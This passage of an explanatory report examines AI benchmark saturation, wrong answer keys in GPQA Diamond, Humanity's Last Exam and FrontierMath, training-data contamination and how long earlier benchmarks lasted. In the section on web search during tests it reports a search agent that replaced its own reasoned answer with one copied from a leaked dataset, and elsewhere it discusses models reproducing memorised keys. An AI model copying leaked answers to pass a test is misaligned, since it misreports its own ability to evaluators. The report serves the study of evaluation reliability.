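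They point out that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations of about 0.9, and that most of the moves were between neighbouring categories. But the moves can be large. The study presents five benchmarks as representative, and its published figures make it possible to recalculate their indices with an exponent of 1:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with exponent 0.5 | Index with exponent 1 |
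|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

All five benchmarks change category, three of them by two or three steps. The number of saturated benchmarks falls from three to one. So the index is reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but the headline figure of 29 out of 60 results largely from the exponent.

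GPQA Diamond had the same problem in the study's data. The top five scores in the snapshot ranged from 87.7% to 82.9%. With 198 questions, the index is 0.88 using the study's exponent and 0.16 using the textbook one. The study lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions, perhaps a slip for the 546 in the extended set. Using 564 with the study's exponent only lowers the index to 0.80, which is still in the high category.

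The finding about test size is partly built into the formula. A larger *n* means a smaller standard error, a larger *R* and a lower index, even if the scores stay the same. If a test of 200 questions has an index of 0.90, a test of 20,000 questions with the same top scores would have an index of 0.35. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but the regression would have found some effect of size even if size had no influence on how models' scores converge.

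The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It has no independent estimate of the ceiling, so it uses the best score so far, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. This is why LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its top score is only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated, but it is still in the very high category and so counts towards the 29.

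Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks by subject and found a similar split. Mathematics tests with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing tests had a high index and top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing tests have a lower ceiling because good writing depends partly on readers' tastes, which aren't available to the model. That may be right, but stagnation would produce the same pattern, and the index alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

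### Whether GPQA Diamond can still separate the best models

The square-root rule makes the standard errors very large. For GPT-5's score of 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The textbook formula gives 2.6, and the index's formula gives 9.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, even an 11-point gap would fail the usual significance test under the index's formula, because the test requires a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. With all 2,500 questions counted, the same gap is nearly 9 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues partly make up for this with a strict cut-off of 0.7 on the index, which requires the gap to be less than 0.6 standard errors.

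Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars tend to be too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, such as GPQA Diamond. They recommend statistical methods better suited to small samples.

The index also treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests, although they answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so pairing the results cancels out much of the chance variation and makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured the paired standard errors for every pair of models in its data, and reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller.

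Even this doesn't separate the top models on GPQA Diamond. In the case most favourable to the leading model, the fifth model missed the same 9 questions and 3 more. If the two were equally good and each of those 3 questions were a coin toss, one model or the other would win all 3 a quarter of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold in a single run, a model that loses no questions needs to win at least 6, a lead of about 3 points. The top fifteen models in Vals AI's ranking are closer together than that. The choice of exponent changes the test's label, but the test no longer separates the best models by any of these methods.

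### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as a failure in itself. When the top models converge near the ceiling of a valid benchmark, one that measures a clearly defined ability, they may have mastered the task. A test of adding two-digit numbers, for example, should saturate and wouldn't need repair.

Converging scores are a problem when they result from a test that is too small or too narrow to reveal the remaining differences between models. Models with similar scores may still differ in how well they handle unfamiliar problems or detect their own errors. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel say the worst case is when a benchmark with known validity problems saturates, because people may then treat the question of what models can do as settled.

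The best model still misses about nine questions on GPQA Diamond, either because it can't solve them or because the answer key could be wrong. If the key is wrong for most of them, the model has nearly mastered the set, though not necessarily the science that the questions were meant to sample.

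## Wrong answer keys and the real ceiling of a test

The answer keys of very hard tests can contain many more mistakes than their makers expect. The makers of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, once assumed for a cautious estimate that 10% of its problems had errors. In June 2026 they corrected or removed 42% of the problems. The best evidence puts the error rate between 3% and 4% for GPQA Diamond and between 15% and 30% for Humanity's Last Exam. These error rates limit how high a model can score by answering correctly.

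### How mistakes get into the key

Checking the answer to a very hard question can take as long as solving it, and few people can do it. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors also had a strong incentive to get questions accepted. The best 550 questions earned between $500 and $5,000 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

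Adversarial filtering makes the problem worse by raising the share of questions with wrong keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the question passes the filter. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to human review. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 had a wrong key and that all of these passed the filter. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. This example simplifies the real process, in which contributors could revise a question and try again, and reviewers rejected many of the 13,000.

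GPQA's makers filtered for agreement between experts instead, which tends to remove wrong keys.

Even when the key is correct, the grading program can fail to recognise a right answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists such grading faults as a third reason a question can be invalid, alongside ambiguous wording and wrong keys. In one physics problem, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), while the key had √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the program gave the model no credit. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* had experts audit 130 answers marked wrong on two physics benchmarks, and attributes 88 of them to faults of this kind. Multiple-choice tests like GPQA largely avoid these faults because the program only has to compare letters.

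### What a flawed key does to a score

Let *e* be the share of questions that are flawed, *p* the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and *m* the share of flawed questions on which its answer happens to match the key. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *e*) + *em*.

A faultless answerer has *p* = 1 and scores 1 − *e* + *em*, which is the test's noise ceiling.

The value of *m* depends on the kind of flaw. If the key is plainly wrong, a correct answer never matches it, so *m* is 0. If two answers are equally defensible, *m* is about one half. If the flaw is an obvious typing error, *m* may be close to 1. Rein describes, in a post on NYU's website, a GPQA question on quantum computing that had faulty wording and a wrong coefficient. One expert got it wrong but afterwards agreed with the key and said a solver could have reached it by elimination. A second expert pointed out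 the faulty wording, but the team had allowed only one round of revision, so the question stayed as it was. A physicist who later contacted Rein could also tell which answer was meant.

Errors in the key matter most when models are near the top. The table assumes that 5% of the keys are plainly wrong:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score | Share of apparent mistakes caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
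| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Errors in the answer key lower a weak model's score only slightly, and most of its apparent mistakes are real. For a very strong model, most apparent mistakes come from errors in the key. These errors also hide progress. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong and a model never matches them, improving from 96% to 98% on the other questions halves its real mistakes but raises its score only from 91.2% to 93.1%.

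### GPQA Diamond

A wrong answer key could get into Diamond only if an expert mistakenly agreed with the question's writer. Rein therefore estimates that 74% to 100% of the questions are sound, and guesses that such mistaken agreement is rare.

Later checks support him. In FindTheFlaws, experts marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to search for wrong keys and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions (3.6%). They did not confirm that these keys were wrong, because judging the questions takes expertise in the subject.

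If 3.5% of the keys are plainly wrong, the ceiling is 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra has the best score in the Artificial Analysis ranking, 96.3%, which is almost exactly at that ceiling and amounts to about seven misses. If these are the seven questions that the experts marked, the model answered every sound question correctly. The match could also be a coincidence, because the model may have missed a few sound questions and agreed with the key on a few flawed ones.

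Two other audits put the error rate much higher. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) cites a report by Zeng that found flaws in at least 26.8% of Diamond questions, including factual errors, missing parameters and transcription mistakes. *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a short Daily News summary of an independent researcher's work, puts the rate at up to 12% across GPQA and two other benchmarks, so the rate for Diamond alone may be lower.

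Current scores would be unlikely if so many keys were plainly wrong. If 26.8% of the questions were flawed, a model would need to answer all the others correctly and match the key on 86% of the flawed ones to score 96.3%. If 12% were flawed, it would need to match the key on 69% of them. Blind guessing among four options would match only 25%. So either most of the reported flaws leave the intended answer recognisable, or the models have memorised the key, or the auditors counted too many flaws.

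Daily News reported that the audit explained why top models seemed stuck at 92–93% on Diamond, and that their accuracy rose to around 98% on the cleaned sets. A faulty key can cause such a plateau, but 93% was not the limit, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the original questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the check covered all 321 text-only questions in those subjects, using an AI agent that searches the literature and some independent experts. Peer-reviewed work contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers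 are wrong* gives a slightly more exact figure for the contradicted answers.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, replied with lower numbers. They had experts audit 300 questions, used the findings to remove or revise similar ones, and then audited another 300. When a reviewer disagreed with the key, the question's author could respond. The final disagreement rate was 15.4% for the whole exam, with a margin of error of about four points. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

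Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how the auditors counted. Phan and colleagues report that their 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. They defend the stricter rule by citing cases where a single reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer. They also say some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search can't confirm them, and some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

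These are good reasons to doubt that all of FutureHouse's 29% are errors. But an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor basis for marking a model wrong, even if it is correct. Letting authors defend their own questions may also have kept the makers' estimate low. The makers announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to deal with such problems.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers, from Alibaba and its Qwen model team, used outside experts and repeated attempts by AI models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Only about a quarter of the exam passed unchanged, but that figure exaggerates the effect on scores, because many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used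 in marking.

The effect on scores gives a better estimate of how many questions were changed. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose 38 points, from 14% to 52%. On the full text-only exam it rose 10 points, or 26% as much. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the published results, so Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of about 26% of the text-only questions. That is close to FutureHouse's figure, although the 26% covers more subjects and includes some questions that models could already answer.

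The seven models finished in the same order before and after the revision, except that the revision broke a tie between two of them. Flawed questions had lowered all their scores by a similar amount, so the original exam ranked the models fairly but underestimated how much they knew.

Some repairs depend on how one reads the question. One question was about a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept drafts from an identical copy of itself. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is the theoretical result, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original answer.

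Physics seems to be in the worst state. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts examined the 98 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. They attributed 86 of the failures to the question or answer key, 4 to the grader, and only 8 to the model. In the experts' judgment, then, at least 43% of the 202 questions were flawed, and they did not look for wrong keys among the questions the model had got right.

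The audit's design affects the corrected scores, because removing 86 questions that a model always fails would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82% even if all of those questions were sound. So the 78.7% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored after the audit is only as reliable as the experts' verdicts. The researchers note that in many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong, which is evidence that they removed the right questions.

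The design also favours GPT-5.6 Sol over its rivals, because a flawed question stayed in the test if only another model missed it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% before the audit, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 75.7% afterwards, three points behind.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath has the best-documented increase in its known error rate. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a researcher several hours, though the hardest take several days. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an early analysis of how far models could get, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed a 10% error rate to be safe.

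In January 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded issues with two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. In May, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A full human review followed. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems.

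This undermines Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which concluded that at most 70% of the problems were within reach of the models of the day. It attributed 10% to errors in the problems and considered the other 20% probably too hard. But 42% is more than that entire 30%, so every problem it counted as out of reach could have been faulty. Some of the errors may have been too minor to change the answer, but the analysis no longer shows that any of the problems were too hard for the models.

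### Using AI to find the errors

AI models are often the cheapest way to check a hard answer key, since they can attempt every question many times, but they are also what the test is meant to evaluate. Removing questions based on the models' answers will raise their scores whether or not the questions were flawed.

Land and Bikel use models' answers in a more careful way. They start from an S-curve for each question, in which the probability of matching the key depends on a model's ability θ:

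*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here e is the mathematical constant, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. For a steadily rising curve, *c* is the probability that a very weak model matches the key and *d* is the probability that a very strong one does. On a sound question, even a very hard one, *d* should be close to 1, because strong enough models will get it right. If the key is wrong, stronger models should match it less often. So Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flag the question if the fit with *d* at 0 is better.

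They applied this to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and flagged 874. GPT-5.4, using the opinions of several other strong models, judged the key wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged questions, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, it judged 95% of the keys wrong. These figures therefore partly reflect agreement among AI models.

Models can agree on an answer that differs from the key and still be wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) looked for questions on which seven runs all chose the same answer and the key gave another. It found two on GPQA Diamond, and warns that models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. The researchers also checked three suspicious Diamond questions by hand, and found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one.

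*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, guards against this in several ways. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received each question and its key but not the other models' answers. The 612 questions it judged included 60 that all twelve tested models had answered correctly, with nothing to mark them. A second AI reviewer then had to defend the key, and a flag counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

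The problems were much less serious than the number of disagreements would suggest. At least eight models agreed on the same alternative answer to 94 of the questions that every model missed, but a problem was confirmed in only 59 of them. Among the 445 questions that divided the four leading models, a problem was confirmed in 60. Of these, only 4 had plainly wrong keys and 2 had outdated ones, while 39 were ambiguous and 15 had a second answer that was just as good. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two or three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. The researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

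Automatic methods also miss errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several automatic warning signs on 373 MMLU questions that experts had checked. The experts had found 9 flawed questions, and the warning signs caught between 2 and 4 of them. The best combination flagged 11 questions, of which 4 were flawed. Nine known flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that an answer key can still contain errors when such a tool finds none.

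### Scores above the ceiling

If a model scores clearly above a test's noise ceiling, it must be matching some of the wrong answers in the key. Rein argues that further gains then come largely from predicting the mistakes that question writers make. This can take skill, as with the quantum computing question, where a good physicist could see what the writer had meant, but the gains are no longer evidence that the model is better at science.

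A model could also have seen the key. Agreement with plainly wrong answers suggests this, because good reasoning doesn't lead to them. Land and Bikel found one such case among reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. On questions whose keys appeared to be wrong, most reward models agreed with the key 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 agreed 78% of the time. Its training data included 40 million comparisons from public datasets, some of which may have overlapped with the tests. Its developers may also have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, and the answers alone can't show which happened.

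The best score on GPQA Diamond is level with the estimated ceiling, so it gives no clear sign that the model has learned errors in the answer key. On the original version of Humanity's Last Exam, the disagreement rate its makers reported implies a ceiling of about 85%, or a few points more if some of the disputed questions are answerable. The claim that human experts average over 90% on that version is therefore implausible as well as unsupported. A model that scored 95% against the uncorrected key would almost certainly be reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

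## Whether models know the science or the test

A model can pick the correct answer without knowing the science. It may have seen the question in training, practised on close imitations, worked backwards from the options, or looked up the answer during the test. All four happen, and on some tests they raise scores by 10 points or more. On GPQA Diamond, the likely inflation is much smaller than the best models' lead of about 26 points over the PhDs OpenAI recruited.

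### Test questions in the training data

Developers try to keep test questions out of their training data, but some get through. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the mistake. Outsiders can't check most leading models this way, because only the developers have the training data.

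Some questions from popular tests are easy to find online, along with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found much of the wording and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. For science, technology and mathematics questions, the share was 18.1%. A model could easily train on such copies, though their presence on the web doesn't prove that any particular model did.

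Memorised answers tend not to help a model when the question changes. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers planted test questions in the training data of their own models, and what the models learned did not carry over to minimally changed versions. Researchers can therefore look for memorisation by rewriting a test, even without access to the training data.

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the rewriting for mathematics. A language model turns each problem into a template, a generator of new values and a program that calculates the answer. The researchers make new versions only if the program reproduces the original answer. They gave the originals and the new versions to 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five attempts per question. The set includes problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, and from Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard but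 less widely used. A program can't calculate the answers to GPQA Diamond questions, so language models checked the new versions of those instead.

| Benchmark | Average on originals | Average on new versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.3 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |
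| GPQA Diamond | 79.3% | 79.4% | +0.1 |

All 16 models did worse on the new AIME problems. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to familiarity, because it was twice as large for the older competition and almost absent for the less familiar Beyond-AIME. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed when the shape had 12 corners. It handled the cases with up to four corners of one colour, which had been enough for the octagon, but made a mistake at five.

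That example also shows a weakness of the method. The 12-sided problem has more cases, so it is harder even for someone who has never seen the original. Cheng and colleagues checked that they had changed the two years' problems by similar amounts, but they acknowledge that the size of a change doesn't measure how much difficulty it adds. Familiarity with the originals probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of the 14-point drop.

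Results on GPQA Diamond are more reassuring. On 871 new versions of its 198 questions, seven models scored lower than on the originals and nine scored higher, and the largest fall was 2.3 points. The two models with the highest original scores, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, fell by 1.0 and 1.9 points, which is small enough to be chance.

Cheng and colleagues do not treat this as a proper test of familiarity, because no program computed the answers and the questions remained multiple-choice. Rewriting can also repair flawed questions, which would hide a real drop in scores. On GSM8K, two strong models both missed 28 of the 1,319 original questions but only 10 of the rewritten ones. If rewriting repaired the roughly 3.5% of Diamond questions that seem faulty, it could have hidden a drop of three or four points. New mistakes in the answers would have had the opposite effect.

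A cleaner method is to write new questions from scratch. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes how Scale AI did this for GSM8K, matching the original's style and difficulty. Some frontier models did about as well on the new questions as on the old ones, but some Phi and Mistral models did considerably worse on the new ones. Contamination can therefore differ a lot between developers, and an average over many models is a poor guide to any one of them.

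### Practice on close imitations

A model can also gain from training on questions that merely resemble the test, which Spiesberger and colleagues call soft contamination. They searched Olmo 3's data for semantic duplicates, which pose the same task as a test question in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, another programming set. Developers' filters mostly look for matching text, so they miss these duplicates. The most effective filter the researchers tried removed only 6.5% of the duplicates found.

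To measure the effect, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on imitations of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its score rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, for which it had seen no imitations. It did not improve on TrueDetective, a related test, which suggests that it had learned to do MuSR rather than to reason better. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The training material also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and some of the gain on MuSR may have come from those.

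Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that imitations make up about 4 in every 10,000 items in real training data. Even at that rate, imitations of MuSR questions raised scores on the unseen half by 10 or 11 points in Olmo 3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers had found no imitations of MuSR in the real data, so the result shows what would happen if MuSR were as exposed as other tests. The models were all fairly small, and the researchers did not test GPQA.

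This kind of inflation is the hardest to rule out for GPQA. Cheng and colleagues' comparison would not detect it, because a model that had practised on thousands of GPQA-like questions would do as well on the rewritten versions as on the originals. It is also unclear how much of the gain should count as inflation. Students learn physics partly by solving physics problems, and practice makes an exam score misleading only if it raises the score without improving anything else.

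### Answering from the options

The options in multiple-choice tests also contain clues to the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing gives 10%. On SuperGPQA, a larger test that its makers wrote with help from language models, it scored 34%, and guessing also gives 10%.

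GPT-4 Turbo generated MMLU-Pro's extra options, and machine-written wrong answers seem to be easier to spot. GPQA's question writers wrote their own wrong answers, and its makers took explicit steps against this shortcut. The experiment shows that the clues exist, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without the special training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options.

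Chandak and colleagues then removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond. Many of its questions don't make sense without them, so they kept only the 126 that human reviewers judged specific enough to have a single answer. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best of the 17 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, got 60%.

Part of that fall is the loss of lucky guesses. With four options, guessing would raise the score of a model that knows 60% of the answers to 70%. The rest is probably because the model can no longer eliminate wrong options, or notice a miscalculation when its result isn't among the four.

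Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found an even larger effect across 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Large models scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. Among reasoning models, picking the option nearest to their own answer accounted for only about 23% of the cases where the options made the difference. In another experiment, models reasoned without the options and then saw a list in which "none of the above" sometimes replaced the right answer. Most scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the full list.

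The 30-to-40-point gap probably overstates how much the answer options help models. Raman and colleagues graded the free-form answers with a strict program that could mark a nearly correct number wrong for having too many digits. The figure also combines all the benchmarks, so the gap on GPQA Diamond may be different.

The answer options matter less when models are compared with experts, because the experts saw the same four. They would distort the comparison only if they help models more than people, which is possible, but neither study tested it. But a chemist in a laboratory doesn't get four options, so a GPQA score overstates how often a model would produce the right answer without them.

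### Looking up the answer during the test

Models with web access can find test questions and their answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gave three of Perplexity's search agents questions from Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy with answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out a wrong answer, then replaced it with the one in the dataset.

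When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If the 15% means percentage points, the copies on that site raised the overall score by about half a point. Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved these copies. Blocking one site doesn't stop leaks from others, though. Limiting the search to pages from before the release of Humanity's Last Exam also lowered scores on it, so later pages, some of which may discuss the exam, were probably helping. On GPQA, turning off web search barely changed scores.

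*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology, chemistry and medicine questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Web search raised the score of Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on these questions from 15.4% to 24.8%, but the agent found an explicit answer to only 3 of them, so copying can explain at most 2 of the 9 points gained. The 4% matches the difference between the agent's score on all the questions and its score on those where its searches turned up no suspicious page. This comparison is weak evidence of inflation because the two sets of questions differ, and a page counted as suspicious merely for being on a site like GitHub.

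Agents find answers to older exams online much more often. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions, the same agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set, MedQA. As people copy and discuss Humanity's Last Exam, its answers may become just as easy to find.

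Anything on the web today may end up in the next model's training data. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a 2026 study in which MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a test of web research, with no web access. The model may have legitimately learned the underlying facts or only learned the published answers, and the score alone doesn't show which.

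### What the broader comparisons show

Developers could also inflate scores by reporting them selectively. Epoch AI checked this by rerunning GPQA Diamond on eight models, one from each developer. The published scores averaged 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, and no single difference was statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The result is good evidence that developers report their GPQA scores honestly, but the check can't detect contamination, because a model that had memorised the questions would do equally well in both runs.

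Comparing public tests with private ones should be more informative, but Akhtar and colleagues' sample included only four private tests. These were about as saturated as the public ones, though with so few, a difference of up to 50 percentage points between the groups could arise by chance. The researchers suggest that keeping a test private doesn't stop scores from converging once developers know what it is like, which fits the experiments on imitations. But a private test will also saturate if models master its subject.

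A recent change to a popular ranking seemed to show a stronger effect. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, a combination of several benchmarks, so that 60% of it now relies on private test sets or withheld answers. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters its developer releases for download, trailed the leader by 3 points on the old index and by 12 on the new one. One explanation is that developers of open-weight models had tuned them more closely to the public tests.

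But the tasks changed at the same time, and harder tasks can widen a gap without any contamination. The scores on individual tests fit this explanation at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, trailed the leader by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, and by 29 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. Artificial Analysis doesn't describe either test as private. On two tests it does call private, the best open-weight model trailed by 27 points in physics and 18 in programming. If contamination were the main cause, the private tests should have shown the larger gaps. A fairer check would compare the same models on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

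### How large the inflation could be

For GPQA Diamond, the rewriting experiment suggests that memorised questions add at most about five points to a leading model's score. This estimate includes the two points GPT-5.1 lost and three or four more that repaired questions might have hidden. It is based on models from late 2025, and newer ones may have been trained on more copies of the test.

Subtracting five points from GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% leaves about 91%, still above the 87% that experts might reach on the most generous assumptions. If practice on imitations added another 11 points, as it did for the small models on MuSR, the corrected score would be about 80%, which is below 87% but still well above the 70% that OpenAI's experts scored. Inflation that large seems unlikely, partly because GPT-6 Astra also solved 72% of a private set of 40 research-level physics questions, whose answers it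 could hardly have memorised.

Researchers could directly measure whether models know the science or the test by having current models and newly recruited experts answer a new set of questions, written and checked the way Rein's team did it.

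## How long earlier benchmarks lasted

Researchers often say that benchmarks wear out faster each time, which the history before GPQA only partly supports. *Dynatask* (2022) describes benchmarks as "saturating with increasing speed". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, write that the image benchmarks MNIST and ImageNet drove progress for years, whereas the cycle now takes months. Two language tests from 2018 and 2019 did wear out much faster than ImageNet, but MMLU, released in 2020, lasted longer than either language test.

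| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Human baseline | Models passed it | Stopped separating the best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1990s | — | — | Before 2021 | — |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2009 | — | — | Before 2021 | Not before 2021 |
| GLUE (language) | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | Between late May and early July 2019 | By July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE (language) | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | December 2020 | Around early 2021 |
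| MMLU (exam questions) | September 2020 | 48.9% | 89.8%, partly a guess | After March 2022 | By June 2024 |
| MATH (competition problems) | March 2021 | 6.9% | 40% to 90% | — | By early 2026 |
| BIG-Bench (over 200 varied tasks) | 2022 | — | — | — | Fell out of use |

A dash means there is no firm figure. The dates in the last column are approximate because a test usually stops being useful some time before anyone reports it in print.

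### What the makers expected

None of the makers said exactly how long they expected their benchmark to last, so we can't measure exactly how far any of them fell short. They mostly commented on the models of the day. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote that solving the benchmark was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". That was true in April 2018, but by July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, and GLUE's makers called the benchmark "no longer a suitable metric" for progress.

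By then, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had a replacement, *SuperGLUE*, which kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six others. They called it "stickier" and expected the gap of nearly 20 points between their best system and humans to be "challenging to close". They thought big gains would require real innovations in areas such as learning from few examples. The gap closed in about 20 months. *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes the Microsoft model that closed it, attributes much of the final improvement to making the model larger.

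MMLU lasted a little under four years, longer than GLUE. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and called it "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost". Eighteen months later, the best score in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) was still only 67.6%. By June 2024, however, scores on MMLU barely separated two of OpenAI's leading models. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced a harder version, reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo differed by 1% on the original and by 9% on the new version.

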